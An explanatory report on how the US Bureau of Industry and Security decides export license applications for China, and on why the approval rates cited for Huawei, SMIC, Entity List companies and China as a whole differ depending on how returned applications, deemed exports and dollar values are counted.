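# Approval rates of US export licenses for technology bound for China

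## How export licenses work and how an approval rate is calculated

The approval rate of US export licenses for China is the share of applications that the US government grants for sending controlled goods, software or technology to Chinese buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides on these applications. It mainly handles dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS, has released data on licenses involving blacklisted Chinese companies. Critics and defenders of US policy have quoted different approval rates from those data and from BIS's annual reports. For 2022, the testimony of two Commerce officials implies a rate of about 70% or 74%, while a former Pentagon adviser put it at 91%. Most of that gap probably comes from different ways of counting applications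 that BIS returned without a decision.

### Who needs a license

Most exports to China need no license. When BIS does require one, it is because of the item, its end use or its end user. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, described these three grounds to Congress in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* (2023).

Item-based controls start with the Commerce Control List (CCL), which describes products by technical specification and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination and end user. Some listed items can ship under a license exception, a standing permission to export without applying for a license. Items that BIS regulates but does not list are labeled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. They are mostly ordinary commercial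 goods and usually need no license. In October 2022, BIS added country-wide controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, so exporting those items to any buyer in China now requires a license.

Controls on end users work through the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that US agencies judge to threaten national security or foreign policy interests. It had over 2,000 entries in 79 countries at the end of fiscal 2022, according to the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An exporter may need a license to send even EAR99 goods to a listed company, but BIS can still grant one. Each entry has its own review policy, which may be a presumption of denial (BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve) or case-by-case review (BIS judges each application on its facts).

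Sources disagree about how many Chinese companies get the milder treatment. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans* quotes Nazak Nikakhtar, acting head of BIS in 2019, telling a House hearing that 81% of the roughly 473 Chinese companies on the list had some case-by-case mechanism. BIS has said that most listed parties face a presumption of denial. Both statements may be right, since one entry can prescribe case-by-case review for some items and a presumption of denial for the rest.

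The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends these requirements to some goods made outside the United States with US technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a version of the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in August 2020. The bureau's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) gives the example of a US firm that knows a foreign customer will use its test equipment to make products for Huawei. The firm needs a license, even though Huawei will never receive the equipment. As a result of the rule, BIS received many applications for mass-market goods over which it had previously claimed no authority.

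### From filing to outcome

An applicant identifies the items, the parties to the deal and the estimated quantity and value. BIS then refers the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each agency recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. BIS can also check the foreign buyer before deciding.

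When the agencies disagree, the case climbs a ladder, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) laid out in its review of BIS:

1. The Operating Committee hears it first. Career officials from the four departments advise, but the chair, a BIS employee, makes the decision. The exceptions are jet engine hot-section technology and commercial communications satellites, where a majority can decide.
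2. An agency that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries from the four departments and the intelligence community decide by majority vote.
3. The next appeal goes to the Export Advisory Review Board, made up of cabinet members, which also votes.
4. The last goes to the President.

Few applications are escalated. BIS processed 40,765 applications in fiscal 2022, while the Operating Committee reviewed 446 cases and 33 went on to the Advisory Committee. The chair's power matters in the cases that reach the Operating Committee. In fiscal 2017 the committee made 112 decisions without consensus, of which 66 were approvals and 18 went against the majority of agencies. The House committee cited this record in arguing for a change to the voting rules. Officials told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial simply to start the dispute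 process, because it gave them information about the buyer that was otherwise hard to get from BIS's separate computer systems.

BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. An approval may carry conditions on what the buyer does with the goods, but a count of approvals doesn't show those conditions or any later changes to them. Defense Department officials gave GAO seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged doing so in five and called those conditions redundant or irrelevant.

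The third outcome, returned without action (RWA), is harder to interpret. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) gives five grounds for it: the applicant asked for the application back, a license exception applies, the item falls outside Commerce's jurisdiction, documents are missing, or BIS could not reach the applicant. If a license exception applies, the export may lawfully go ahead. An exporter whose documents were missing may file again, in which case the same deal enters the statistics twice. Nikakhtar (2023) testified in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* that licensing officers have also returned applications to avoid a dispute between agencies. Some exporters then dropped the sale, while others shipped anyway, reasoning that their applications had not been denied.

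### Why company-level data stay confidential

License applications identify the buyer, seller, items and quantities in a proposed sale, which is information useful to competitors. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 therefore protects the applications from public disclosure unless the commerce secretary finds that release serves the national interest. BIS publishes totals by country and type of item, but not for individual companies.

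The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) provides protected information when the chair or ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction requests it, according to its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). The law forbids the committee to publish what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Totals are easier to release. When Michael McCaul, then the committee's chairman, requested data on Entity List companies in China for the first quarter of 2022, BIS shared the documents with the ranking member's staff at the same time. McCaul then published aggregated outcomes "on a bipartisan basis", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*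 (2023). The public record therefore depends a good deal on which data a few members of Congress chose to request.

### Three formulas

Write A for the number of applications approved in a period, D for those denied and R for those returned without action. Three rates are in common use:

- **Without returns:** A / (A + D)
- **With returns:** A / (A + D + R)
- **By value:** the dollar value of approved applications / the dollar value of all decided applications

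The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* provides the numbers for an example. BIS reviewed 1,482 applications for Taiwan, approved 1,350 and denied one, which leaves 131 returned. Dividing approvals by the total of approvals and denials gives 99.9%. Dividing approvals by all applications reviewed gives 91.1%, which BIS calls the approval rate. By value, the approval rate is about 84% ($3.6 billion of $4.3 billion).

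An approval rate that excludes returned applications leaves out some failed attempts to export, while one that includes them counts some applications as failures even though the export needed no license. A rate that accounted for the reason for each return would fall between the two, but BIS's totals do not break returns down by reason, so nobody outside the agency can calculate it.

The value rate relies on applicants' estimates of what they might ship over the life of a license, generally four years, and BIS says that exporters leave a substantial number of licenses partly unused. Worldwide, BIS approved applications worth $226.1 billion in 2022, but companies exported only $7.7 billion of goods from the United States under BIS licenses in fiscal 2022. The comparison is rough because the second figure excludes shipments from third countries and technology sent electronically, but approved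 value clearly does not measure trade. Declared values can also be too low. Nikakhtar described an applicant that declared controlled software at $1 because the value was in the computer sold with it.

All three formulas exclude exports that did not need a license. Nikakhtar testified, citing BIS's report for 2022, that only 0.7% of US exports to China required one. Counting the rest as approved would push any approval rate above 99%, but according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *An Update on the Changing Environment for Exports to China*, much of the rest is farm produce, plastics, chemicals and industrial machinery. The more serious omission is sensitive technology that BIS has not yet put on the control list.

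The approval rate also leaves out pending applications and those that exporters never file because they expect a refusal. If BIS takes a year to decide on an application, the exporter cannot ship during that time, but the approval rate does not change. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes a survey of US technology exporters in which more than half of respondents reported average reviews of over 180 days, against a statutory benchmark of 90.

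### The competing rates for 2022

The three figures came from Alan Estevez, the under secretary who headed BIS; Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration; and Stephen Coonen, who had advised the Defense Department on technology exports to China until he resigned in protest.

| Witness | Approved | Period | Returned applications | Deemed exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
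| Estevez | 69.9% | Fiscal 2022 (October 2021 to September 2022) | Counted | Not stated |
| Kendler | About 74% | 2022, apparently the calendar year | Counted | Counted |
| Coonen | 91% | 2022 | Not stated | Not stated |

Estevez's written testimony, which the Reuters reporter David Shepardson covered, put denials and returns together at 30.1%. *US closely scrutinizing export requests to China* (Shepardson, 2023) reported that BIS denied or returned 26% of 5,064 applications, and Kendler's 74% is the remainder. The longer quotation in *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (Sumaira FH, 2023) shows that Kendler included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. She also gave an average processing time of about 90 days, while Estevez gave 77, so the two were evidently describing different sets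 of applications.

Deemed exports may explain most of the four points between them. BIS rarely refuses one: in 2020 it denied three of 482 for Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts 4,553 China applications for 2022 without them, 511 fewer than Kendler. If BIS approved nearly all of those 511, Kendler's rate for everything else falls to about 71%. (CSET labels its count fiscal 2022. The worldwide total it quotes alongside, 39,045, is the one in BIS's Taiwan report, and that report's totals do not add up to the fiscal-year figure in BIS's annual report. The count is therefore probably for the calendar year, like Kendler's.)

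The 91% figure cannot be fully traced. At the House hearing of May 11, 2023, Coonen attributed it to a BIS report on trade with China released that week, but he did not give the denominator. He most likely used the first formula, which leaves out returns, though this is an inference from arithmetic. BIS's usual method counts returns and would give about 71%. If returns are left out, about 3,240 approvals at a 91% rate imply some 320 denials, and the remaining 990 or so applications would be returns. That is about three returns for every denial, which is plausible given that the worldwide ratio in fiscal 2022 was nearly six to one.

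Comparisons between countries depend on whether returned applications are counted. Coonen (2023), in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*, called China's rate of "over 91 percent" not far from that of US partners and allies. That rate excludes returned applications, while the 91.1% that BIS published for Taiwan includes them. With returns counted, the rates are about 71% for China and 91% for Taiwan, a gap of about 20 percentage points. Without them, the rates are 91% and 99.9%.

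### CSET's comparison

CSET ran the same test over a longer period, fiscal years 2018 to 2022, excluding deemed exports and counting Hong Kong as part of China. The average approval rate was about 93% without returned applications (CSET's text also gives 92%) and 73% with them. CSET was criticizing press coverage such as The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022), which reported approval rates of 94% for 2020 and 88% for 2021. The newspaper disclosed that it had omitted returned applications, but not in the headline.

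CSET preferred the lower rate as the more accurate picture of what BIS does. That is reasonable for describing workload but less convincing for measuring strictness, because CSET attributed returned applications to missing or late information from the applicant and did not address those returned because no license was needed.

A second CSET snapshot compared applications by value, which changes the results more. In fiscal 2021 BIS denied China applications worth more than those it approved, even though it approved most applications by number. Denials rose from $0.69 billion in fiscal 2020 to $291.6 billion a year later. (CSET's text labels these amounts as millions, which cannot be right given its total of $204.8 billion for 2022.) Its two-year average implies denials of about $66 billion in 2022, roughly a third of the value under review. BIS therefore approved at most 68% of applications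 by value in 2022, the year for which Coonen gave an approval rate of 91%.

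## From the Huawei and SMIC figures to the Entity List data of March 2023

On November 9, 2020, Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, for quarterly data on BIS licensing. His letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) republished with his later requests, asked for every application under the Entity List, the FDPR and the rules on military end users, with the applicant, buyer, item, value and decision. BIS answered that the data were too hard to compile. In March 2021 McCaul complained that much of the same information had just appeared in a Reuters article, according to the committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November*.

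BIS sent its first data on May 18, 2021, covering only Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's top chipmaker. The committee voted on October 21 to release the data, which cover decisions from November 9, 2020, the date of McCaul's letter, to April 20, 2021. The rates below come from *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, a detailed breakdown by the law firm Foley Hoag.

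| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57.4 million) | 1 ($57.4 million) |
| Approval rate with returns | 69.3% | 91.3% |
| Approval rate without returns | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Approval rate by value | 67.3% | 97.2% |

Foley Hoag gives a total of 169 Huawei applications, but the outcomes add up to 163. The other six may have been pending when the data ended. The 69% approval rate in press reports is 113 approvals divided by 163, and dividing by 169 gives 67%.

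The Huawei and SMIC figures probably also overlap. The denied SMIC application was worth $57,408,000, and the two denied Huawei applications were worth $57,408,002 together. The simplest explanation is that one application named both companies and the other Huawei applicant declared a value of $2. If so, some approvals may also appear twice in the 301 licenses that Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported.

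### Did BIS deny less than 1%?

McCaul has repeatedly cited one statistic from these data, though not always about the same companies. In March 2022 he and Senator Marco Rubio wrote that BIS was denying less than 1% of applications to sell technology to SMIC. That July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Urges BIS to Provide Legally Required Documents Before Hill Testimony* applied the figure to Huawei and SMIC together. In early 2023 he told Defense News that "less than 1%" were declined, without naming a company. He also said that $60 billion "went into Huawei", which assumes that all the licensed goods were shipped.

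He was right about SMIC, for which BIS denied one of 206 applications (0.5%). BIS denied three of 369 applications for the two companies together (0.8%, or 0.99% excluding returned applications). For Huawei alone, it denied 1.2%, so the claim was wrong, though not by much. The claim also leaves out the 65 applications that BIS returned, which were 18% of the total and worth about $31 billion.

A bigger problem is that the data released in October show just two Huawei denials. *Biden administration adds new limits on Huawei's suppliers* (Freifeld, 2021) described a Commerce Department document from January 2021, in the middle of the period, which showed that the outgoing Trump administration had decided to deny 116 Huawei licenses with a face value of $119 billion and to approve four worth $20 million.

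Procedure may explain part of the gap. Commerce had sent suppliers notices that it intended to deny their applications. According to ITPro's *Trump halts supplies to Huawei in parting shot*, a company had 20 days to respond to such a notice, and Commerce had its own 45-day period. Even if they ran consecutively, these periods would have ended in late March, about four weeks before the data end, so they do not fully explain it. Most of the denials probably became final after April 20, since CSET puts denials for all of China at $291.6 billion in fiscal 2021, which ran through September.

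Adding the 116 planned denials to the Huawei figures would cut its approval rate from 69% to about 41%, assuming none of them are among the 48 returned applications. Freifeld and Alper (2021) reported in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* that the Commerce Department called the release an "arbitrary snapshot". That objection is strong for Huawei, although BIS could have answered it by supplying the longer series that McCaul had asked for.

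The SMIC figures have a different explanation, which is the wording of the rule. SMIC's listing applied the strict policy only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, the most advanced kind. A machine that can also make older chips is not uniquely required for advanced ones, so most sales did not fall under that policy. McCaul and Rubio asked Commerce to raise the threshold to 16 nanometers and to cover anything "capable of producing" such chips. An approval rate of 91% is roughly what one would expect from the original wording, whoever reviewed the applications.

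### The Wall Street Journal's analysis

In August 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported approval rates for China as a whole, rather than for Huawei and SMIC alone, of 94% in 2020 and 88% in 2021. It warned that a change in how the data were compiled made the two years hard to compare. The 2020 rate excluded returned applications and was based on 2,652 approvals, which implies about 170 denials.

The article also reported that less than half a percent of the $125 billion in US exports to China in 2020 had required a license. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 18% of the exports, or $22.6 billion, were items on the Commerce Control List, but only $478 million of those, or 0.4% of all exports, needed a license. The other 97.9% of the listed items were exported without one. Until May 2020, BIS had waived the requirement for many items controlled for national security reasons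 if the Chinese buyer was civilian.

This second figure is a better measure of the reach of US controls than the 94%. The Washington Examiner's *Commerce Department approves nearly all tech exports to China, analysis finds* reports that US chip sales to China rose from $2.6 billion in 2017 to $6.94 billion in 2021. The 2021 total is more than 14 times the value of all the listed goods that needed a license in 2020, so most of those chips probably never went through licensing.

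### The release of March 2023

McCaul became chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2023 and repeated his earlier requests, now threatening "compulsory process". BIS then supplied data on every Chinese company on the Entity List, but only for decisions from January 3 to March 31, 2022. At a hearing on February 28, McCaul disclosed that BIS had approved licenses worth more than $23 billion, and he added in a statement that day that it had denied 8%. The committee published the underlying counts on March 3 in *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* (2023).

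Freifeld (2023) reported in *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* that BIS had decided 242 applications, approving 192, denying 19 and returning 31. The approval rate is 79.3% including returned applications and 91.0% excluding them. McCaul's 8% is the 19 denials divided by all 242 applications, so treating the remaining 92% as approvals would overstate the 79.3% rate by 13 points.

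The House Foreign Affairs Committee also reported that 115 of the approved licenses included controlled technology. BIS denied 15 applications for controlled items, according to a note on the committee's data sheet. Excluding returned applications, BIS approved 88% of applications with controlled technology and 95% of the rest. If all 31 returned applications had involved controlled technology, counting them would lower the first rate to 71%. BIS was evidently stricter with controlled items, but it still approved most of them.

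### BIS's reply

BIS argued in a statement sent with the data, in nearly the words it had used in 2021, that approvals alone were not "sufficient to draw accurate conclusions" about its policy. It also pointed out that previous administrations had set the review policies for some well-known companies, and that these were not simply presumptions of denial. Alan Estevez had made the same point at the hearing, saying that the rule for Huawei "allows things below 5G, below cloud level to go", according to the trade newsletter WTTL. The statement also made arguments about the numbers themselves, some better supported than others.

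BIS publishes a review policy for each listed company, so exporters mostly file applications that they expect to succeed. William Reinsch, a former export control official, had made much the same point in *The Rant Continues*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that replied to the Journal. He wrote that the approval rate had stayed near 90% for at least 30 years because companies do not apply when they know they will be refused. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* adds that applying is slow and expensive, and compares BIS licenses with the State Department's licenses for arms exports. US law has prohibited arms sales to China since 1989, but the department denied only 0.7% of applications in fiscal 2021 because exporters rarely apply to make sales that are plainly forbidden.

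For example, suppose exporters are considering 100 sales, of which BIS would allow 20. If they apply for those 20 and for two others that they wrongly expect BIS to allow, BIS approves 91% of the 22 applications. Now suppose BIS would allow 80 of the 100, and exporters apply for those 80 and misjudge eight others. BIS again approves 91% of the applications, although it would allow four times as many sales.

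But exporters can only screen their own applications if they know the policy, and Huawei's suppliers in 2020 often did not. The Trump administration decided to refuse 116 of their applications, while about 300 more, with stated values of $296 billion, were pending. President Trump had eased restrictions on sales to Huawei while he wanted a trade deal and tightened them later. Officials then wrote new guidance on which technologies were capable of 5G and applied it to roughly 150 disputed applications, according to a Reuters account carried by NDTV. Self-selection is therefore a poor explanation for Huawei's approval rates in those months, though it explains high rates well when the rule is settled. No one can measure it directly, because BIS has no record of sales that exporters give up before applying. It also doesn't address McCaul's main complaint that the published policies allow too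 much.

BIS next argued that the licenses "primarily involve" EAR99 and other items that raise no significant security concern. The 2021 data support this fairly well. Freifeld and Alper reported that 80 of the 113 Huawei licenses and 121 of the 188 SMIC licenses were for non-sensitive goods, which needed a license only because the buyer was on the Entity List. BIS later gave examples of what it had approved for Huawei, including exercise equipment, office furniture and touch sensors for tablets. Other Chinese buyers need a license mainly for sensitive goods, but listed companies may need one even for ordinary goods like these. This helps explain why listed companies had a higher approval rate in early 2022 (79%) than China as a whole did that year (70% to 74%).

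The 2022 data fit the argument less well, since 60% of the approved licenses contained controlled technology. The committee may have counted items that are on the Commerce Control List only for antiterrorism reasons, a light form of control that does not normally require a license for China. BIS's phrase "other items" could also cover some controlled goods. Foley Hoag noted that, according to BIS, nearly half of the 2021 items in even the least controlled categories (EAR99 and antiterrorism-only) were semiconductors. Neither release lists the types of chips, so the data don't show whether they mattered to Huawei or SMIC.

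BIS also wrote that a listed company may be only an intermediary in the sale. The license requirement applies to any listed party in the transaction, even if somebody else will use the goods. BIS had told the committee in 2021 that in many cases the end user was not Huawei or SMIC, and the $57,408,000 application that seems to appear in both companies' sets would be such a case for at least one of them. This weakens the common description of every license as a sale to a blacklisted company. But BIS has never said how many such cases there were, so nobody can correct the totals for them. An intermediary that resells US goods also earns money from them, and it may divert them.

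BIS's position on the dollar values is well supported. The values are exporters' estimates for the life of a license, and Commerce told Freifeld and Alper that around half of all licenses are used. The totals are also implausibly large as a measure of trade. Five months of Huawei approvals came to $61.4 billion, about half the value of all US exports to China in 2020. BIS reviewed China licenses worth $112 billion that year, up from $6.9 billion in 2019, while listed goods worth $478 million shipped under license. The shipment figure omits EAR99 goods and products made abroad, so the true gap is smaller. Much of the growth in license values came from the FDPR. BIS says that values for Huawei "increased exponentially" after it applied the rule.

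None of this shows how much was shipped. Counting used licenses does not help, because a license counts as used even if the company ships only a single crate. The value of refused applications needs the same discount, because it too is estimated by the exporters. This includes the more than $337 billion in applications for listed Chinese companies that BIS denied, revoked or returned in 2021, which the agency has cited as a sign of its control.

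BIS's last argument was that totals do not show the conditions on a license, which can be severe. Freifeld saw one Huawei license, revised in March 2021, that barred use of the items "with or in any 5G devices", even for parts that have nothing to do with 5G. Another ruled out military, 5G, critical infrastructure, enterprise data center, cloud and space uses. Both required Huawei or its customers to keep a parts control plan and to show their inventory records to the US government on request. A supplier with such a license could sell much less than the word "approved" suggests. But BIS has not said how many licenses carry such conditions, or how often it checks that buyers obey them. McCaul's letter of November 2020 had asked for the date and result of every site inspection, and by January 2023 BIS had given him only the licensing data for Huawei and SMIC in response.

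The statement added that the totals do not show how many returned applications were never refiled. BIS did not give that share, though it has the records to calculate it and so to show whether 79% or 91% is the better approval rate for early 2022.

### Controlled items for Huawei

McCaul wrote to Estevez again on March 6, 2023. Reuters had reported on January 31 that the United States had stopped granting licenses for Huawei, but Estevez told the hearing that the policy was still "under assessment". In his letter, released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), McCaul objected that BIS seemed to turn down "few if any" applications for Huawei, including those for controlled items. He asked whether BIS had stopped issuing licenses, whether it would revoke or renew the existing ones, and for their number and value.

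This charge was harder for BIS to answer than the $23 billion figure, because it excluded non-sensitive goods such as office furniture. The 2021 data partly support it. Of Huawei's 113 approved licenses, 33 were for more than non-sensitive goods, and BIS denied only two applications of any kind. The letter also cited an August 2021 Reuters report that BIS had licensed chips for video screens and sensors in cars. Those approvals are consistent with the rule Estevez described, under which an item can be on the control list and still fall below the 5G threshold.

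However, "few if any" seems inaccurate as a description of the whole period since 2020, given the refusals of January 2021. The claim cannot be checked for early 2022 because the committee published combined figures for all listed Chinese companies. BIS denied 15 applications for controlled items in that quarter, and any number of them, from none to all, could have been for Huawei.

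## The committee's 90-day review and the six-year data, December 2023 to 2024

In October 2022 McCaul said BIS would face a 90-day review if he became chairman, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. He published the result, which covered all of BIS's work on China, on December 7, 2023. He concluded that the agency had enabled a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023).

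### The 98% figure

McCaul's broadest evidence was that nearly 98% by value of the Commerce Control List items exported to China in 2020 went without a license. The figure, from the Congressional Research Service, is accurate. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee introduced it by writing that listed items "generally require a BIS license", which is misleading because many listed items need no license for China.

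Most listed goods go to other countries without a license too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, US companies in 2020 exported $6.5 billion of goods under its licenses, $14.3 billion under license exceptions and $152.6 billion of listed items that needed no license. About 96% of listed goods worldwide therefore left without a license, so China's 98% mostly reflects how the control list works. McCaul still has a narrower point, because one might expect a strategic rival to need licenses more often than the average country, and China needed them less often (2% of listed goods against 4%). But the mix of goods may explain that, because exporters may not try to sell their most sensitive products to China.

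McCaul reported that, for goods that did need a license, BIS approved nearly 90% of applications in 2021 and, as of August that year, more than 95% of those for items controlled for national security reasons. Both rates come from Coonen. WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* noted that McCaul drew extensively on Coonen's work. The overall rate is close to The Wall Street Journal's 88%, which left out returned applications. McCaul did not say whether the national security rate leaves them out.

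The regulations help explain the high rate for national security items. They set a "general policy of approval" for such items when the Chinese buyer is civilian. The presumption is denial when an item would make a direct and significant contribution to China's military, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The outcome therefore depends on whether BIS believes the buyer is civilian. McCaul thought BIS should never assume this, because under China's policy of military-civil fusion the army can obtain any useful technology a private company holds. He gave examples of US technology reaching Chinese weapons programs but did not estimate how often licensed goods end up there. BIS had little basis for an estimate either, because from 2016 to 2021 it made about 55 end-use checks a year in China, where roughly 4,000 licenses were active.

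### Commerce and the other agencies

McCaul also argued that Commerce might be abusing its power to decide disputed applications in the Operating Committee. He published three years of figures.

| Fiscal year | Cases | Decided without consensus | Of these, approved | Against the majority of agencies | Appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 | 19 | 26 |
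| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 | 23 | 18 |

McCaul stressed that decisions without consensus rose by 60%. Decisions against the majority rose more slowly, so their share of the disputed decisions fell from 16% to 13%. The figures do not separate China from other countries, and they do not show whether the chair overrode the majority to approve exports or to deny them.

If the committee had voted, at most 60 outcomes would have changed in three years, unless agencies had started to dispute more applications because they expected to win. BIS decides around 40,000 applications a year, so the approval rate would hardly have changed. Those cases could still matter a lot, since agencies are most likely to dispute applications for sensitive technology.

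One case in the review is at odds with the view that Commerce overrules the security agencies. An exporter applied to send controlled technology to a company that BIS had listed for its role in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense both favored approval because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. The State Department was concerned, but the license was granted despite the presumption of denial. Majority voting would probably have led to the same result.

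McCaul's complaint about classification may be more important. BIS decides whether an item belongs on the control list, and other agencies cannot appeal. Officials told his staff that BIS routinely ignored their advice. If BIS classifies an item so that it needs no license, nobody files an application, so the other agencies have nothing to review and the decision is not reflected in approval rates.

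### Remedies and replies

McCaul proposed a policy of denial for all exports to China of items controlled for national security reasons, and wanted the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote. Coonen wanted a tied vote to mean denial and a majority vote for denial to be final. For companies on the Entity List, McCaul wanted a presumption of denial on every item, defined so that BIS would refuse licenses "essentially in every instance". He also wanted each listing to cover the company's whole corporate network, or at least any subsidiary in which it owns a stake of half or more.

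He argued that a policy of denial would cost little, because licensed exports of controlled items to China were worth $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1% of all US exports there. That small share also limits what the policy could achieve. BIS can only deny an export that requires a license, so most of the 98% would continue unless BIS also changed which items need one. McCaul asked BIS to review the uncontrolled EAR99 items, and argued that some are sensitive because EAR99 was the category BIS denied most often for listed Chinese companies in early 2022. This is weak evidence, since BIS may deny an ordinary item because of who is buying it. Also, 15 of the 19 applications it denied that quarter included controlled items, which are spread over many categories.

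BIS did not respond to a request for comment on the review, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the trade journal AJOT. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had just asked for more money for enforcement, comparing BIS's $200 million budget to "the cost of a few fighter jets". McCaul and two other Republican leaders replied that the problem was "political will" and that extra money would depend on reform.

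Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary, defended the agency's approach before a House subcommittee five days after the review came out. In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2023) described a "scalpel approach" that restricts key technologies without undue harm to ordinary trade. She repeated that exporters rarely apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse, and noted that applications for China had fallen by 26% between 2021 and 2022. That fall is poor evidence that exporters were holding back, because applications involving listed companies had reached an unusual peak in 2021.

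Her better argument was that a US control acting alone is like "damming half the river" if companies elsewhere sell the same product. McCaul accepted the premise. He noted in his review that another government may license a sale that BIS has refused, and he called for binding agreements with allies. The two sides differed over what to do before such agreements exist. Under a policy of denial, US companies would lose sales immediately, but the benefit would depend on how many of the items China could buy elsewhere, which McCaul did not estimate.

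Lawyers for exporters mostly discussed the burdens of the review's proposals rather than the approval rates. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* warned that majority voting would make favorable decisions harder to get, and that the Entity List proposal could make controlled sales to listed companies "much more difficult if not impossible". McCaul intended these effects. Baker McKenzie disputed his claim that prosecutors can hardly ever prove a willful violation, because the Justice Department regularly wins convictions.

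### The inspector general's audit

In *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 76 licenses drawn at random from the 17,801 applications for China that BIS approved in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and found none that BIS had approved contrary to the regulations. BIS decided 24,048 China applications in those years, including those it returned, which implies an approval rate of 74%, close to CSET's 73%.

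For each license, the auditors read the file and interviewed the licensing officer. They checked that the form was complete, that BIS had validated the parties' names and addresses, and that the item matched its classification. They compared the stated end use with the item's normal use in industry and searched for the buyer on US restriction lists. They also confirmed that BIS had considered its enforcement staff's advice and referred the application to the right agencies, and that a senior officer had signed off on it.

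The result is evidence against McCaul's suggestion that BIS was failing to refer applications as its own rules require. It doesn't settle how much weight BIS gave to the replies. The sample was also small. The inspector general gave a margin of error of zero, which is what the standard formula produces when a sample contains no errors. A simple random sample of 76 with no errors is still compatible, at 90% confidence, with an error rate of up to 3%, or about 530 licenses. (The actual sample was weighted toward certain kinds of application, so this is approximate.)

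The larger limit is that the auditors tested whether BIS followed its rules, so the audit does not address McCaul's main argument that the policy was too weak. Under the original SMIC policy, for example, BIS could correctly have licensed a machine for SMIC that could make both older and advanced chips. An auditor would pass that approval, even though McCaul would cite it as proof of the policy's weakness. The audit also did not cover refused applications or exports that needed no license.

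The same auditors did find a weakness in the October 2022 rules, which let US companies share advanced chip technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States without a license. The inspector general took no position on whether to allow this but objected that BIS had no program to assess whether the companies' safeguards worked. BIS agreed to act and planned more outreach to the companies.

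The 2024 audit did not examine what happened to goods after BIS approved their export. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed BIS's checks after shipment and its handling of potential violators, and concluded that BIS had done too little to enforce its controls on exports to China and Hong Kong. BIS can evidently follow its licensing rules and still fail to find out whether buyers comply with export controls.

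### BIS's summary of July 2024

On July 2, 2024, BIS published a summary of its decisions from 2018 to 2023 on applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List. The committee had asked for the data and received more than BIS made public, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024).

BIS decided 3,934 applications and approved 2,641 of them, or 67%. By value, it approved $335 billion of $880 billion, or 38%. The other 1,293 applications, worth $545 billion, were denied, revoked or returned, but the data combines these three outcomes. It therefore can't be used to calculate the approval rate excluding returned applications, which was 91% for early 2022.

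The two rates differ because unsuccessful applications were worth much more on average, about $422 million compared with about $127 million for approved ones.

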